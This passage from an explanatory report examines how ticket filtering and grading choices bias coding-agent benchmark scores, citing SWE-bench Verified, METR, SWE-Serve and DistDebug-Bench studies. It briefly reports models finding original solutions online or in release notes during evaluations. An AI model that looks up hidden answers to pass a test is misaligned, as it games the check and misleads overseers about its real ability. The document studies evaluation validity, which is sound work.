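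Difficulty with setup can skew a task set toward some kinds of work, even if nobody decides to exclude anything. Wang and colleagues started with 137,048 pull requests that already had tests and linked issues, and ended with 11,133 tasks, or 8%, compared with 5.5% for SWE-rebench V2. Their success rate at getting projects to run was 41% for Python but only around 10% for C, C++ and C#. An AI lab might write its experiments in Python and its low-level hardware code in C++. If its setup tools were equally uneven, the task set would contain far too many experiment tasks and too few hardware tasks.

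The clarity filter removed only 8,300 items, far fewer than the requirements for tests and linked issues did. Three language models judged each issue, and an item stayed only if all three rated its description adequate. The number is low partly because every item at this stage already had a linked issue and a working test, so the worst cases had probably gone. The judges also seem to have been lenient. When Badertdinov and colleagues tested their chosen prompt against human labels, it caught only about 10% of the issues that reviewers had marked as underspecified. Three judges should catch more, but many vague issues presumably remain in the final set.

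### Requests that Meta removes as untestable

*REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) is the best published account of this filter inside a company. It describes a pipeline at Meta that turns developers' requests to an AI coding assistant into evaluation tasks. Each task keeps the developer's exact words, including internal jargon and unexplained references. The fail-to-pass tests come from Meta's own test system, and the hidden solution is the code change that the developer's colleagues approved after the conversation with the assistant.

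A language model reads the developer's first message and assigns it to one of 17 types. Bug fixes, feature requests and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) count as testable. Debugging investigations count as untestable, as do requests for code explanations, documentation only, or user interface changes only. The pipeline also removes automated template messages and any request that names the finished change, since an agent could look up the answer. In the published case study, Jha and colleagues used only conversations with a single request, which excluded all work in which a developer and an assistant went back and forth.

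Filtering reduced tens of thousands of candidate changes to 132 tasks. Jha and colleagues don't give the exact starting number, but the retention rate must be around 1% or less.

To check the sorting, two of the researchers labelled 100 requests by hand, half of which the model had classified as testable. The model's labels matched their joint verdict on 87. Of the 50 requests the model had excluded, 10 were testable, including some like "Can you add some logs", which it had misclassified as an investigation. Jha and colleagues accept this because such mistakes shrink the benchmark without adding bad tasks. But five of the ten were requests for code that resembled investigations, so the mistakes also bias the selection against requests of that kind.

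A later step, which removes tests with no real connection to the code change, also affected some kinds of task more than others. Compared with an earlier version of the pipeline, it kept all the fixes to types, builds and formatting, and about 84% of feature requests. It kept only about 60% of tasks that delete unused code, which rarely make a failing test pass.

The pipeline has another bias, which would exist even if every request were testable. It links a conversation to a code change only if the developer accepted code from the assistant and kept it in the final version. If the assistant produced nothing useful and the developer gave up or did the job by hand, the request never becomes a candidate. An AI system had therefore already contributed usefully to every task in the set. Even so, the five models that Jha and colleagues tested solved between 42.9% and 58.2% of the tasks, with Claude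 Opus 4.6 at the top. The researchers say the set is "likely skewed toward cleaner, better-specified tasks". If they are right, the success rate on all requests from Meta's developers could be lower still.

### How removing faulty tasks corrects a score

Some tickets should be excluded because their tests can reject correct work. An agent might fix the data loader perfectly but fail because the hidden test looks for a helper function whose name appears nowhere in the ticket. The score is then lower than it should be. A vague ticket can have the same effect if it allows two reasonable readings and the tests accept only one.

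OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to filter out flawed tasks. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and 500 were kept. The reviewers looked for unfair tests, vague descriptions, and software setups in which tests failed whatever the agent did. These flaws all make an agent look worse than it is, so a rise in scores after removing them can be a correction rather than inflation.

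Even this review missed many faulty tasks. By early 2026 the best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models were causing the remaining failures. It picked the 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details. For example, one task's tests import a function, `get_annotation`, that the issue doesn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. One of these tasks came from a pull request that fixed three separate issues, and its tests covered all three even though the agent saw the description of only one.

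The faulty tasks total about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. If they were truly impossible, no model could legitimately score above about 84%, which left little room above 80.9%. OpenAI's other reason for dropping the benchmark in February 2026 was contamination, meaning that models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning mentioned a parameter that could have come only from the project's later release notes. In its own analysis of SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI called the error rate relatively low. The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model had trouble with, which makes the two views easier to reconcile.

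OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place. It later withdrew the recommendation after an audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, led it to estimate that about 30% of those tasks were broken as well. OpenAI's explanation is that issues and pull requests are records of people working together, often through long discussions, and don't naturally form clean, isolated tasks. The same is true of internal tickets.

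Faults can also raise a score. For about 9% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the engineers most often complained that the tests were too weak and could pass an incomplete fix. In an early version of their pipeline, Jha and colleagues found tests that had failed only because of a temporary infrastructure problem and later passed even when the agent submitted nothing. Auditing only the tasks that models fail, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified, is a good way to find tests that reject correct work, but it will miss most of the tests that accept bad work.

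### Telling a faulty task from a missing type of work

Removing a faulty task is different from removing a type of work, though both can appear in a spreadsheet as rejected rows. Evaluators can repair a faulty data-loader task, or replace it with another small bug fix, without changing the mix of work. But if they reject every request to make a page less confusing because no program can score it, repairing the remaining tasks won't restore that type of work to the evaluation.

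Evaluators can check a task by asking whether a good engineer with the same ticket and access would have passed. If not, the task is faulty, and leaving it out makes the score more accurate. If nobody can tell because the task has no test, the evaluators should record a gap in coverage.

Vague tickets are a difficult case because they are part of engineers' real work but can't be tested fairly. Any hidden test for "make the results page less confusing" would be unfair, yet the engineer who received that ticket dealt with it, probably by asking colleagues what confused them and trying a few versions.

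Removing vague tickets can make an agent's score too high. Suppose an agent passes 48 of 80 well-specified tasks but only 1 of 20 vague ones, because the vague tasks' tests accept only one interpretation of the ticket. Its score is 49%, and dropping the vague tasks raises it to 60%. If human reviewers would have accepted 8 of its 20 attempts at the vague tasks, the fair score is 56%. Dropping those tasks therefore reduces the error from seven percentage points to four, but the score is now too high instead of too low.

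In SWE-rebench V2, Badertdinov and colleagues used a language model to label possible problems in their tasks, then compared clean tasks with flagged ones of similar size and language. Given three attempts at each task, Gemini 3 Flash solved 34% of the clean tasks and 4% of the flagged ones. The flagged tasks include both faulty and legitimate ones. One label covers tests that expect an unstated name, which are plainly faulty. Another covers tasks in which the agent's fix broke something elsewhere in the project, which Badertdinov and colleagues say is often a legitimate failure. A third covers descriptions that refer to outside web pages, but it is normal for a ticket to link to a design document. Dropping every flagged task would correct the score by removing faulty tasks, but would also inflate it by removing legitimate tasks that agents tend to fail.

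Repairing a task is usually better than deleting it. When a test depended on a name that the issue didn't mention, Wang and colleagues kept the task and added the name to the description as a hint. This makes the grading fair, but it also gives the agent a clearer description than the original developer had. If the hard part was working out what to build, the task no longer tests that.

### METR's comparison of tests with human review

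All of this matters much less if agents are equally good at work that tests can and can't check. A difference is plausible because AI developers increasingly train models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Models therefore get a lot of practice at work that programs can score. METR hypothesised in August 2025 that this would make AI systems better at such work, and that benchmarks would overstate how useful the systems are. It thought this might help explain why AI had slowed software developers down in its 2025 trial even though models did well on benchmark tasks of similar length.

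METR tested part of this idea on 18 issues from that trial. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a large JavaScript library, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The original developers had spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. METR chose issues whose developers had written unit tests, gave each issue to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and checked the result with the developers' tests, which the agent never saw. METR threw out runs in which the agent had found the human solution online.

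The agent passed the tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's staff then read one attempt at each of 15 issues to see whether a maintainer could accept it without substantial extra work. None of the 15 was good enough, including the four that had passed every test.

| Problem | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
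| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair an attempt that had passed the tests. That is about a third of the time the original developers took to do the whole job, so the agent's work had some value but was far from finished. The estimate is rough because METR's staff made it by comparing the agent's code with the human version, without asking the developers.

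Fifteen attempts is a small sample, and an agent with a true success rate of 10% would fail all 15 about a fifth of the time. The projects also had unusually high standards for documentation and testing, so a research team writing throwaway experimental code might have accepted some of the same attempts. In addition, METR used a simple agent without much tuning.

A more basic limitation is that METR compared two ways of scoring the same 18 tickets, all of which had tests, so the study can't show how the agent would do on tickets without them. METR points out that tickets with many tests may be more clearly scoped than ordinary ones. The results fit the hypothesis, since the agent was much weaker at the parts of the job that the developers' tests didn't cover. But those parts aren't quite the same as the parts a program can't check. For example, the agent made many formatting errors, which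 a program can easily detect. A direct answer would require comparing scores on kept and dropped items, which a project called RealSWE has done.

### Results with newer models

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) repeated the comparison on a larger scale. Four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 pull requests by AI agents, covering 95 issues and five models from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written the code. Maintainers evidently often disagree with one another or with their own earlier decisions, so METR scaled the AI results to that human baseline.

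After this adjustment, the maintainer acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the test pass rate. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the attempts that passed. This is much better evidence than the 15 attempts from 2025. The gap is smaller than the first study suggested, but the issues were also far easier. The average human fix was about 17 lines long, compared with more than 500 in the earlier study.

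METR warns against treating the gap as a limit on what the models could do. A human developer would normally revise the code after getting comments, but the agents had only one try. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the style complaints.

The study gives little support to the idea that the gap is widening. Scores from maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores from tests, but the uncertainty was large. When METR counted only models that had led the field at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with even larger uncertainty. Some of the progress was in quality that the tests don't measure. For instance, the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality. Even if training on checkable rewards slows progress in qualities that tests don't measure, it hasn't stopped models from improving in them.

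An evaluation that relies only on hidden unit tests, as OpenAI PRs did, may similarly overstate success even on the tickets it keeps. This grading error adds to any score inflation from the choice of tickets. It is hard to guess how large the error would be for OpenAI, because people wrote its tests specially for the evaluation, and those tests may cover more than ordinary developers' tests do.

The models in METR's second study are now more than a year old, and the closest evidence for current ones comes from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. For *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked maintainers of 36 open-source projects to write tasks and the standards a change must meet for them to accept it. The grading combines tests with checks on style, scope and the quality of the agent's own tests. An attempt that fails any essential criterion gets zero. In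 June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks and stricter criteria. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on it and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%.

These scores show that current models often fall short of what a maintainer would accept on hard tasks. They don't show how far test results overstate success, because Cognition doesn't report how many of the same attempts would have passed on tests alone. They also don't measure the share of ordinary work that the models could do. Maintainers picked the original tasks by hand, and Cognition wanted them to be difficult, so FrontierCode has its own selection bias, which probably lowers the scores.

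## Dropping tickets that need the cluster or the team

A ticket can be clear and come with a good test but still be unsuitable for an evaluation because the work takes hundreds of chips or depends on something only a colleague knows. Evaluators usually run each attempt in a container on one machine, with no connection to the rest of the company, so they drop tickets that an agent can't complete under those conditions. In the running example, these include the tickets about the failing training run and the changed default setting.

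### Why evaluators use one machine

The most obvious reason to drop tickets that need the cluster is the computing time they use. RE-Bench is METR's set of machine-learning research tasks, each meant to take an expert about eight hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used about 2,000 H100-hours for all its work with RE-Bench. (An H100 is one of Nvidia's GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing in AI.) A single attempt at a ticket that tied up 512 H100s for four hours would use about as much. Evaluators want several attempts at dozens of tasks for every new model, and the lab's researchers want the same chips.

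Security is another reason. An agent with access to the cluster could interrupt a colleague's training run, fill up shared storage, or copy the files of an unreleased model. Evaluators often test models that nobody knows well yet, so keeping those models in a container is sensible.

A cluster also changes from day to day, which makes results hard to repeat. Suppose a training run fails because of a faulty network cable. If a technician replaces the cable before an evaluator packages the ticket, the failure is gone. Results can vary even on one chip. In *SWE-Serve*, Williams, Farris and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 53 tasks and repeated the checks on their speed tests across several machines because timings differed. They also rejected one candidate because its numerical results on the GPU weren't reproducible.

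Some failures appear only across many machines. When a lab splits a model across hundreds of chips, the chips constantly exchange results, and one slow chip can hold up all the others. This can't happen on a single chip. Other failures take time to appear. A training run may look healthy for two weeks and then become unstable. Scheduling, or deciding whose jobs run on which chips and when, is almost absent with one job on one machine. A server that answers ten test requests correctly may run out of memory when thousands of people use it at once.

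Evaluators can sometimes keep a small version of large-scale work. In one RE-Bench task, the agent has to predict the best combination of model size and training length for a given compute budget, using only experiments that each use less than a fiftieth of that budget. Researchers make similar predictions before a large run. But the task ends with the prediction, so the agent never has to keep the large run going.

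Kwa and colleagues list several ways RE-Bench and their other tasks differ from real work. A program scores every result, which makes the tasks less open-ended. The agent doesn't have to coordinate or compete with anyone, its surroundings mostly stay the same unless it changes them, and a single mistake rarely ruins an attempt. An engineer looking after a large training run has to deal with other teams while it continues, and a bad decision about when to restart it can waste days of computing.

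### What SWE-Serve and SWE-GPU-Bench leave out

SWE-Serve is a public benchmark that applies the one-machine filter to work AI labs also do. Williams and colleagues, from NVIDIA and the University of California, Berkeley, built it from changes to SGLang, open-source software that runs trained models and returns their answers to users. Every task had to run on ordinary processors (CPUs) or a single H100 GPU. They chose this limit to reduce costs, let more people run the benchmark, and keep the hardware standard. They acknowledge that the limit excludes work on several GPUs or machines, including splitting a model between chips and coordinating them.

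The rule also excluded candidates that needed Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs or were only for other platforms, such as AMD's chips and Ascend processors. A lab with a similar rule would lose work on its newest hardware and on any chips it designs itself. Such work may be unusually hard for a model because it has little public code to learn from, though SWE-Serve doesn't test this.

Selection started with 786 possible source records. Screening left 203, which became 156 candidate tasks, counting revised versions. Of these, 53 entered the benchmark. At the last stage, 14 candidates needed hardware outside the limit. For another 14, the accepted solution wouldn't run or the intended behaviour couldn't be shown properly in the test environment. The first count understates the effect of the hardware rule because screeners had already used it to remove some of the original 786 records.

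SGLang's maintainers nominated four recent pull requests, and two passed a screening that required an accepted solution and suitable hardware. Four pull requests are too few to estimate a retention rate, but a lab won't gain much by asking its cluster engineers for candidate tasks if the next filter removes tasks that need a cluster.

A topic label can hide this loss. Four of the 53 tasks are in a category called distributed execution and scheduling, but three of them run on a CPU alone. Their tests check the logic of code written for many machines without running it on them. None of the four tasks could show how an agent handles a failure across 500 chips.

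The most cluster-like tasks in SWE-Serve seem harder for AI. Among the GPU tasks, success was 29 percentage points lower on the six whose tests involve operations that overlap in time and must be coordinated. It was 21 points lower on tasks that require the software to track information from one operation to the next. Both difficulties grow when work spreads over many machines, so the omitted tickets could well be even harder. But six tasks are weak evidence for this, and they may be hard for other reasons, such as the size of the change.

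Limited hardware can also weaken the tests on the tickets that remain. For 19 SWE-Serve tasks, some of the tests start a server with a real model and send it requests. Agents passed all the tests in 45.9% of attempts at these tasks. When Williams and colleagues rescored the same code without the server tests, the pass rate rose to 69.4%. A lab whose containers couldn't run the model would have to rely on the remaining tests, and might report a similarly inflated score.

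Removing any test can turn a failure into a pass, so Williams and colleagues also removed equal numbers of other tests, on the 12 tasks where they could make a fair comparison. This turned an average of 8 failures into passes, compared with 16 for the server tests, so the server tests seem to catch problems that the others miss. But both numbers are small out of 396 attempts, and the uncertainty range for the difference just includes zero.

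The best models on SWE-Serve, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each succeeded on 75% of attempts. Williams and colleagues also rejected 28 candidates because models solved them too often, and 13 because no model had solved them. The hardware limit probably raises the score and removing easy candidates lowers it. The published results don't show which effect is larger, so the 75% figure could be too high or too low for SGLang work in general.

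*SWE-GPU-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 417 tasks from 30 public projects and ran each on a single Nvidia GPU, either an H100 or an older A100. It excluded tasks that needed private infrastructure or outside services. This rule probably removes relatively little of a public project's work, since strangers have to be able to build its code. It could remove much more of a lab's work, because the lab's code may depend on internal storage, an internal job scheduler and several private databases.

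They also limited the number of files and lines in a change. This excluded release engineering (preparing a new version of software for its users) and architectural migrations (moving a large body of code to a new structure). Such changes were left out because they bundle many edits together and evaluators can't easily turn them into one task with its own fail-to-pass test, rather than because of any need for GPUs. But they also tend to require a lot of coordination. Before replacing an old data format, an engineer may have to find everyone who uses it, agree on a date, and keep both formats working in the meantime.

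Larger changes were harder for agents even within the limit. Chen and colleagues broke down the results of four older models by the number of files in the accepted solution, and all four did worst on changes to five or more files. GPT-5.1-Codex, for example, solved 37.5% of tasks with one or two files and 21.4% of those with at least five. The decline wasn't steady, since two of the models did best on three or four files, so extrapolating to a migration that touches 2,000 files would be risky.

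The benchmark also removes setup work from the tasks it keeps, because evaluators install the required software and prepare the build before the agent starts. GPT-6 Astra's code compiled every time, and the agent solved 58.3% of the tasks, but neither result measures whether it could have set up the software itself. That setup can take a new engineer a day or more.

### Tickets that have to make sense on their own

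The need for cluster access is easy to notice because the task won't run without it, but missing team context is harder to spot. The ticket for the changed default setting might read only "As agreed, please switch the default." The engineer knows which setting this means, who agreed to the change, and that another team's scripts rely on the old value. An agent that sees only the code and the ticket can't find this out.

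Context can also help engineers diagnose a bug faster, as Kwa and colleagues point out. Someone who has maintained a program for years may recognise a bug because a similar one appeared last spring. They also know whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch today or a thorough fix next week, so they could make different choices from an equally skilled engineer who lacks that context.

Evaluators can drop such a ticket or rewrite it. A rewritten version might name the setting, give the new value and warn about the other team's scripts. That would be fair, but easier than the original job. Keeping the ticket would raise the retention rate, even though the rewrite had removed the part that depended on the team.

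*DISTDEBUG-BENCH* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a filter works. It contains 120 real bugs from 11 distributed systems. The agent gets the bug report, any attached logs, and the code from before the fix, and has to identify the lines that caused the failure. The agent doesn't have to write a fix, so the task doesn't need a test. The task doesn't need a cluster either, because the report describes what happened on one.

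A lab could turn the failing training run into this kind of task if somebody had saved the logs, but the agent would have to work from evidence that other people had collected. It couldn't restart half the machines to see whether the problem moved, or ask the person on duty what had changed.

Each bug had to be diagnosable from the report and its attachments alone. Annotators checked this by hand and removed or ignored later comments that revealed the cause. Jiang and colleagues give counts for each stage for one of the systems, ZooKeeper, which helps coordinate the machines in a cluster.

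| Stage | ZooKeeper issues | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Public issues | 4,789 | |
| Automatic candidates | 99 | Filters removed unfixed bugs, feature requests, sparse reports and unsuitable fixes |
| Inspected by hand | 50 | Researchers took a sample |
| In the benchmark | 18 | Annotators accepted bugs with a sufficient report and a clear location in the code |

Annotators accepted 18 of the 50 issues they inspected, or 36%. The other 49 candidates dropped out only through sampling, so dividing 18 by all 4,789 issues would be misleading. If those 49 were similar, about 36 of the 99 candidates would have qualified, or 0.7% of all the issues. Many of the rest were feature requests or other items that don't belong in a debugging test. The counts don't show how many of the 32 rejected issues lacked context and how many had a cause that annotators couldn't trace to particular lines.

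Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the selection bias, saying that the benchmark covers "labelable distributed-system bugs rather than all incident-response work" and excludes failures whose fixes consist mainly of configuration changes or broad restructuring. Excluding configuration fixes could matter a lot for an AI lab, since a wrong setting can ruin a training run even when the code has no mistakes.

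Among the bugs that passed, agents did much better when the report pointed to the right code. GPT-6 Astra found 94.8% of the responsible pieces of code on 16 bugs whose reports named a responsible function, and 65.6% on 42 bugs whose reports named no relevant function, file or class. For the older GPT-5.2-Codex, the figures were 82.8% and 44.9%. None of these reports had a usable record of where the program had crashed. The gap narrowed from 38 percentage points to 29, so newer models have become better at working from vague reports, but they still do much worse on them.

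The annotators judged that all of these reports contained enough information for a diagnosis. Agents would presumably do worse on the rejected reports that lacked it, if they had no other source of information.

### METR's test on its own pull requests

Kwa and colleagues measured how much context matters using five recent issues from one of METR's repositories. They split one issue that contained two unrelated jobs, making six tasks. The issues didn't need tests, because the people who maintained the code graded each attempt as they would a colleague's pull request. An attempt scored 1 if it was ready to merge, 0.75 if it had only trivial faults, 0.25 if it needed small changes before merging, and 0 if it needed fundamental rework.

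They compared the maintainers' times with those of skilled outside contractors who were new to the code. They also gave the tasks to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Contractor times are available for four of the tasks.

| Task | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's score | o1's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a plotting step that can't find a file | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 | 0.875 |
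| Correct the weighting in a statistical method | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 | 0 |
| Do the smaller half of the split issue | 5 minutes | 69 minutes (on a slightly different version) | 1 | 0.85 |
| Add simple comments to ten Python files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 | 0 |

The contractors took 5 to 19 times as long as the maintainers, and two of them still produced work that did not get full marks. All three models scored zero on the two tasks without contractor times. Maintainers had taken 20 minutes on one of these tasks and almost four hours on the other.

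The contractors' times predicted the models' success much better than the maintainers' times did. On METR's main set of tasks, o1 succeeded about half the time when a task took a skilled outsider 39 minutes. Based on the maintainers' times of 5 to 20 minutes, o1 should have done very well on the four tasks, while the contractors' times implied a success rate a little under half. Its average score was 0.43, much closer to the contractor-based prediction, although the score includes partial credit and so isn't quite a success rate.

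The commenting task, for example, was the simplest job for the maintainers, yet the three models failed to complete it in about 30 attempts.

Four tasks from one repository can't establish a general rule, and the models are now old. The difference between the two groups is harder to dismiss. Kwa and colleagues also asked contractors to do four SWE-bench Verified tasks that annotators had labeled "under 15 minutes". The contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The annotators had estimated the time for an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code.

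If a lab checked its selection by comparing the hours employees logged on kept and dropped tickets, similar hours wouldn't show that the tickets were equally hard, because employees work faster on tickets they already know a lot about. A ticket that takes its owner five minutes can take an outsider an hour and a half, and if the METR result holds more widely, the outsider's time is a better guide to an agent's chances.

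Context also helped with grading. When different maintainers scored the same work, the correlation between their scores was 88–91%, compared with 50–60% for contractors. Maintainers were also faster, averaging 3.5 minutes per attempt compared with 8 for contractors. A lab that hires outsiders to judge tickets without tests may therefore get unreliable scores on the work that depends most on the team.

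### Messiness ratings

METR also looked at whether AI success was related to features of real work that its tasks often lacked. Kwa and colleagues rated tasks on 16 yes-or-no properties and added them up into a "messiness" score. The properties include surroundings that change on their own, mistakes that can't be undone, real-time coordination, and the need to look for missing information. Another is difficulty telling what caused an effect, which is close to the problem of the failing training run. The example is a distributed computing system that occasionally slows down for reasons the agent hasn't been told, so it can't tell whether its own changes are responsible.

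The tasks weren't very messy, averaging 3.2 out of 16 with none above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. On HCAST, METR's larger set of software tasks, each additional point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length would predict. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation in success that length didn't explain.

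This supports the view that a set of tidy tickets produces too high a score, but we can't use it to calculate the error for cluster work. A task with a messiness score of 12 would be almost nine points above the average, and at 8 percentage points each, its success rate would drop by about 70 percentage points. Many tasks have a success rate below 70% to begin with. Kwa and colleagues also warn that they chose the properties partly because they expected them to be hard for the models of the time. The relation may therefore look stronger than it should, and it may not hold as well for later models.

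Between January 2023 and May 2025, agents' success rate on tasks that take people less than an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both the messier and the tidier group. If the same were true of a lab's tickets, an evaluation that left out messy work would overstate how much agents can do but still give a fair idea of how fast they are improving.

### Whether the dropped tickets are harder for AI

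The evidence so far suggests that agents would do worse on the dropped tickets than on the kept ones if they attempted both in the same container. They wouldn't necessarily do worse at work. A skilled person in the same position would struggle too, as METR's contractors did, but companies normally give new employees documents, introduce them to the team, and expect them to ask questions.

The comparison with newcomers has limits. METR's contractors often didn't know the tools, and one had to ask what DVC was (it's a program for managing data). The models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of the codebase. A short introduction to the software might have helped the contractors a great deal while hardly helping the models.

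An agent that works inside a lab may also have much of what the test leaves out, such as access to chat channels, design documents and the cluster's logs, and the ability to start jobs. OpenAI's agents already help to monitor training runs, so some of them must have at least part of this access. Work that needs the cluster isn't necessarily hard, either. OpenAI reports that its agents are far more successful at monitoring training runs than at writing code that serves models.

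Giving a model more access can greatly improve its results on the same tickets. Jiang and colleagues tested a model on 66 bug reports that didn't name the responsible code. It identified 21.1% of the responsible functions from the report alone and 46.7% when it could also read the repository. In a test by Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 24.3% of GPU tasks when it received the files that needed changing and had to answer in a single response, and 55.3% when it could explore the repository, build the code and run it. GPT-6 Astra improved less, from 49.2% to 58.3%.

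Neither experiment added a cluster or a team's chat history, so they can't show how much those would help. Agents can also fail to use information they already have. In one DistDebug-Bench task, every agent run that Jiang and colleagues examined opened the log containing the decisive error early on. The successful runs searched the log for errors of that type, while others looked at particular lines or searched for a different subject and missed it. An agent with access to ten years of chat would have much more text to search and could easily make the same mistake.

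More information can even mislead an agent. Kwa and colleagues took a task in which o1 had to find a fact in a collection of files, scrambled the file names, and stopped saying which report to look in. People then took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions had called the report the "AR report", but its title was "ARA report", so o1 often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing, and guessed. This is only one task with an old model, but it shows that the same change can make a task harder for people and easier for AI.

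The error in the score depends on how much access to the cluster and the team helps the agent. Suppose a lab keeps half its tickets, and in the container an agent completes 60% of those and 20% of the rest. The average is 40%, so the reported 60% seems 20 percentage points too high. But suppose that with normal access at work, the agent would complete 65% of the kept tickets and 50% of the dropped ones. It would then complete 57.5% of all tickets, and the reported score would be only 2.5 points too high. If access raised success on the dropped tickets only to 30%, the reported score would be 12.5 points too high.

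A lab can't settle this by giving the agent all its records, because the records of a finished ticket often contain the answer. Williams and colleagues let three models use the internet in a pilot and found that GPT-5.6 Terra, at its second-highest effort setting, had retrieved material from the original solution on 17% of tasks. In DistDebug-Bench, 102 of GPT-5.4's 360 attempts contained the hidden identifier of the original issue, a sign that the model might have found the historical fix. After Jiang and colleagues removed later changes from the code history, the number fell to 4. To test the changed default setting fairly, a lab would have to restore its chats and documents to their state just before the change, including the conversation in which the team agreed to it.

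## Calculating how far selection moves the score

Most of the filters described so far seem to remove tickets that are harder for agents, so they probably inflate the score. The inflation could be two percentage points or twenty. Its size depends on how strongly a ticket being kept correlates with an agent solving it, and simple algebra gives the exact relation.

### Covariance between being kept and being solved

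Every ticket in the full record has two numbers, K and S. K is 1 if evaluators kept the ticket and 0 if they dropped it. S is 1 if the agent solves the ticket and 0 if it fails. For a dropped ticket, S is the result the agent would get if somebody ran it on that ticket.

1. The success rate on the whole work mix is the average of S.
2. The score on the kept tickets is the number both kept and solved, divided by the number kept. Dividing both numbers by the total number of tickets gives the average of K × S divided by the average of K, and the average of K is the retention rate.
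3. Subtracting the first result from the second gives (average of K × S − average of K × average of S) ÷ average of K.

The part in brackets is the definition of the covariance between K and S. It is positive when kept tickets are solved more often than dropped ones, and negative when they are solved less often. So:

score inflation = covariance of kept and solved ÷ retention rate

The six items from the research engineer's two weeks provide a check on this calculation. Evaluators kept only the data-loader fix, and the agent solved that and the old script. The covariance between being kept and being solved is 1/6 − (1/6 × 2/6), or 1/9. Dividing by the retention rate of 1/6 gives 2/3, which matches the difference between the score of 100% and the true success rate of 33%.

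If a ticket's chance of being kept is unrelated to whether it gets solved, the covariance is zero and so is the inflation, however few tickets remain. The inflation depends on which tickets are dropped, not why, so a rule about disk space inflates the score as much as a rule about difficulty if both remove the same tickets.

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng used this identity to study errors in large surveys. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018), he calls it a trivial variation on a result from 1954 and stresses that it is exact. It holds however the tickets were selected, but it requires the recorded outcomes to be correct, so grading errors are a separate source of error. A lab also can't calculate it from the evaluation alone, because the lab normally doesn't know S for the tickets it dropped.

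### Meng's formula

A covariance is hard to interpret by itself. A correlation is easier because it always lies between −1 and 1. Meng rewrites the identity as a product of three terms, where f is the retention rate:

score inflation = correlation × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × standard deviation

The correlation is between a ticket being kept and the agent solving it. The standard deviation measures how much outcomes vary across all the tickets. If each ticket is either solved or not, and the agent solves a share p of them, the standard deviation is √(p × (1 − p)). This is 0.5 when the agent solves half the tickets and 0.4 when it solves a fifth, so differences in the standard deviation rarely change the result much.

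The middle term can make an enormous difference. The table uses a correlation of 0.05 and an agent that solves 56% of all tickets.

| Retention rate | √((1 − f) ÷ f) | Score inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 2.5 points |
| 10% | 3.0 | 7.4 points |
| 5% | 4.4 | 10.8 points |
| 1% | 9.9 | 24.7 points |

At 1% retention, even a correlation of 0.05 makes the score almost 25 points too high. The public pipeline of Badertdinov and colleagues kept about one pull request in 920. At that rate, a correlation of only 0.005 would add about 7.5 points to the score. Nobody has measured the correlation for that pipeline, so the 0.005 is hypothetical.

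Keeping fewer tickets does not by itself inflate the score. If a lab halves its retention rate for every type of work, the kept tickets have the same mix as before and the expected score stays the same. The middle term grows, but the correlation shrinks to match. The table holds the correlation fixed, which real filters won't do, but it shows that even a weak correlation can shift the score substantially when few tickets are kept.

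Random selection keeps the correlation close to zero. In a random draw from a log of N tickets, the correlation is typically about 1 ÷ √N in size, or roughly 0.03 for 1,000 tickets, and is as likely to be negative as positive. A small random sample can therefore be more accurate than a huge selected one. Meng used a survey on the 2016 US presidential election to estimate a correlation of about −0.005 between whether a person's answer was in the data and whether that person reported voting for Donald Trump. With that correlation, an estimate of Trump's share based on answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, is no better than one from a random sample of about 400.

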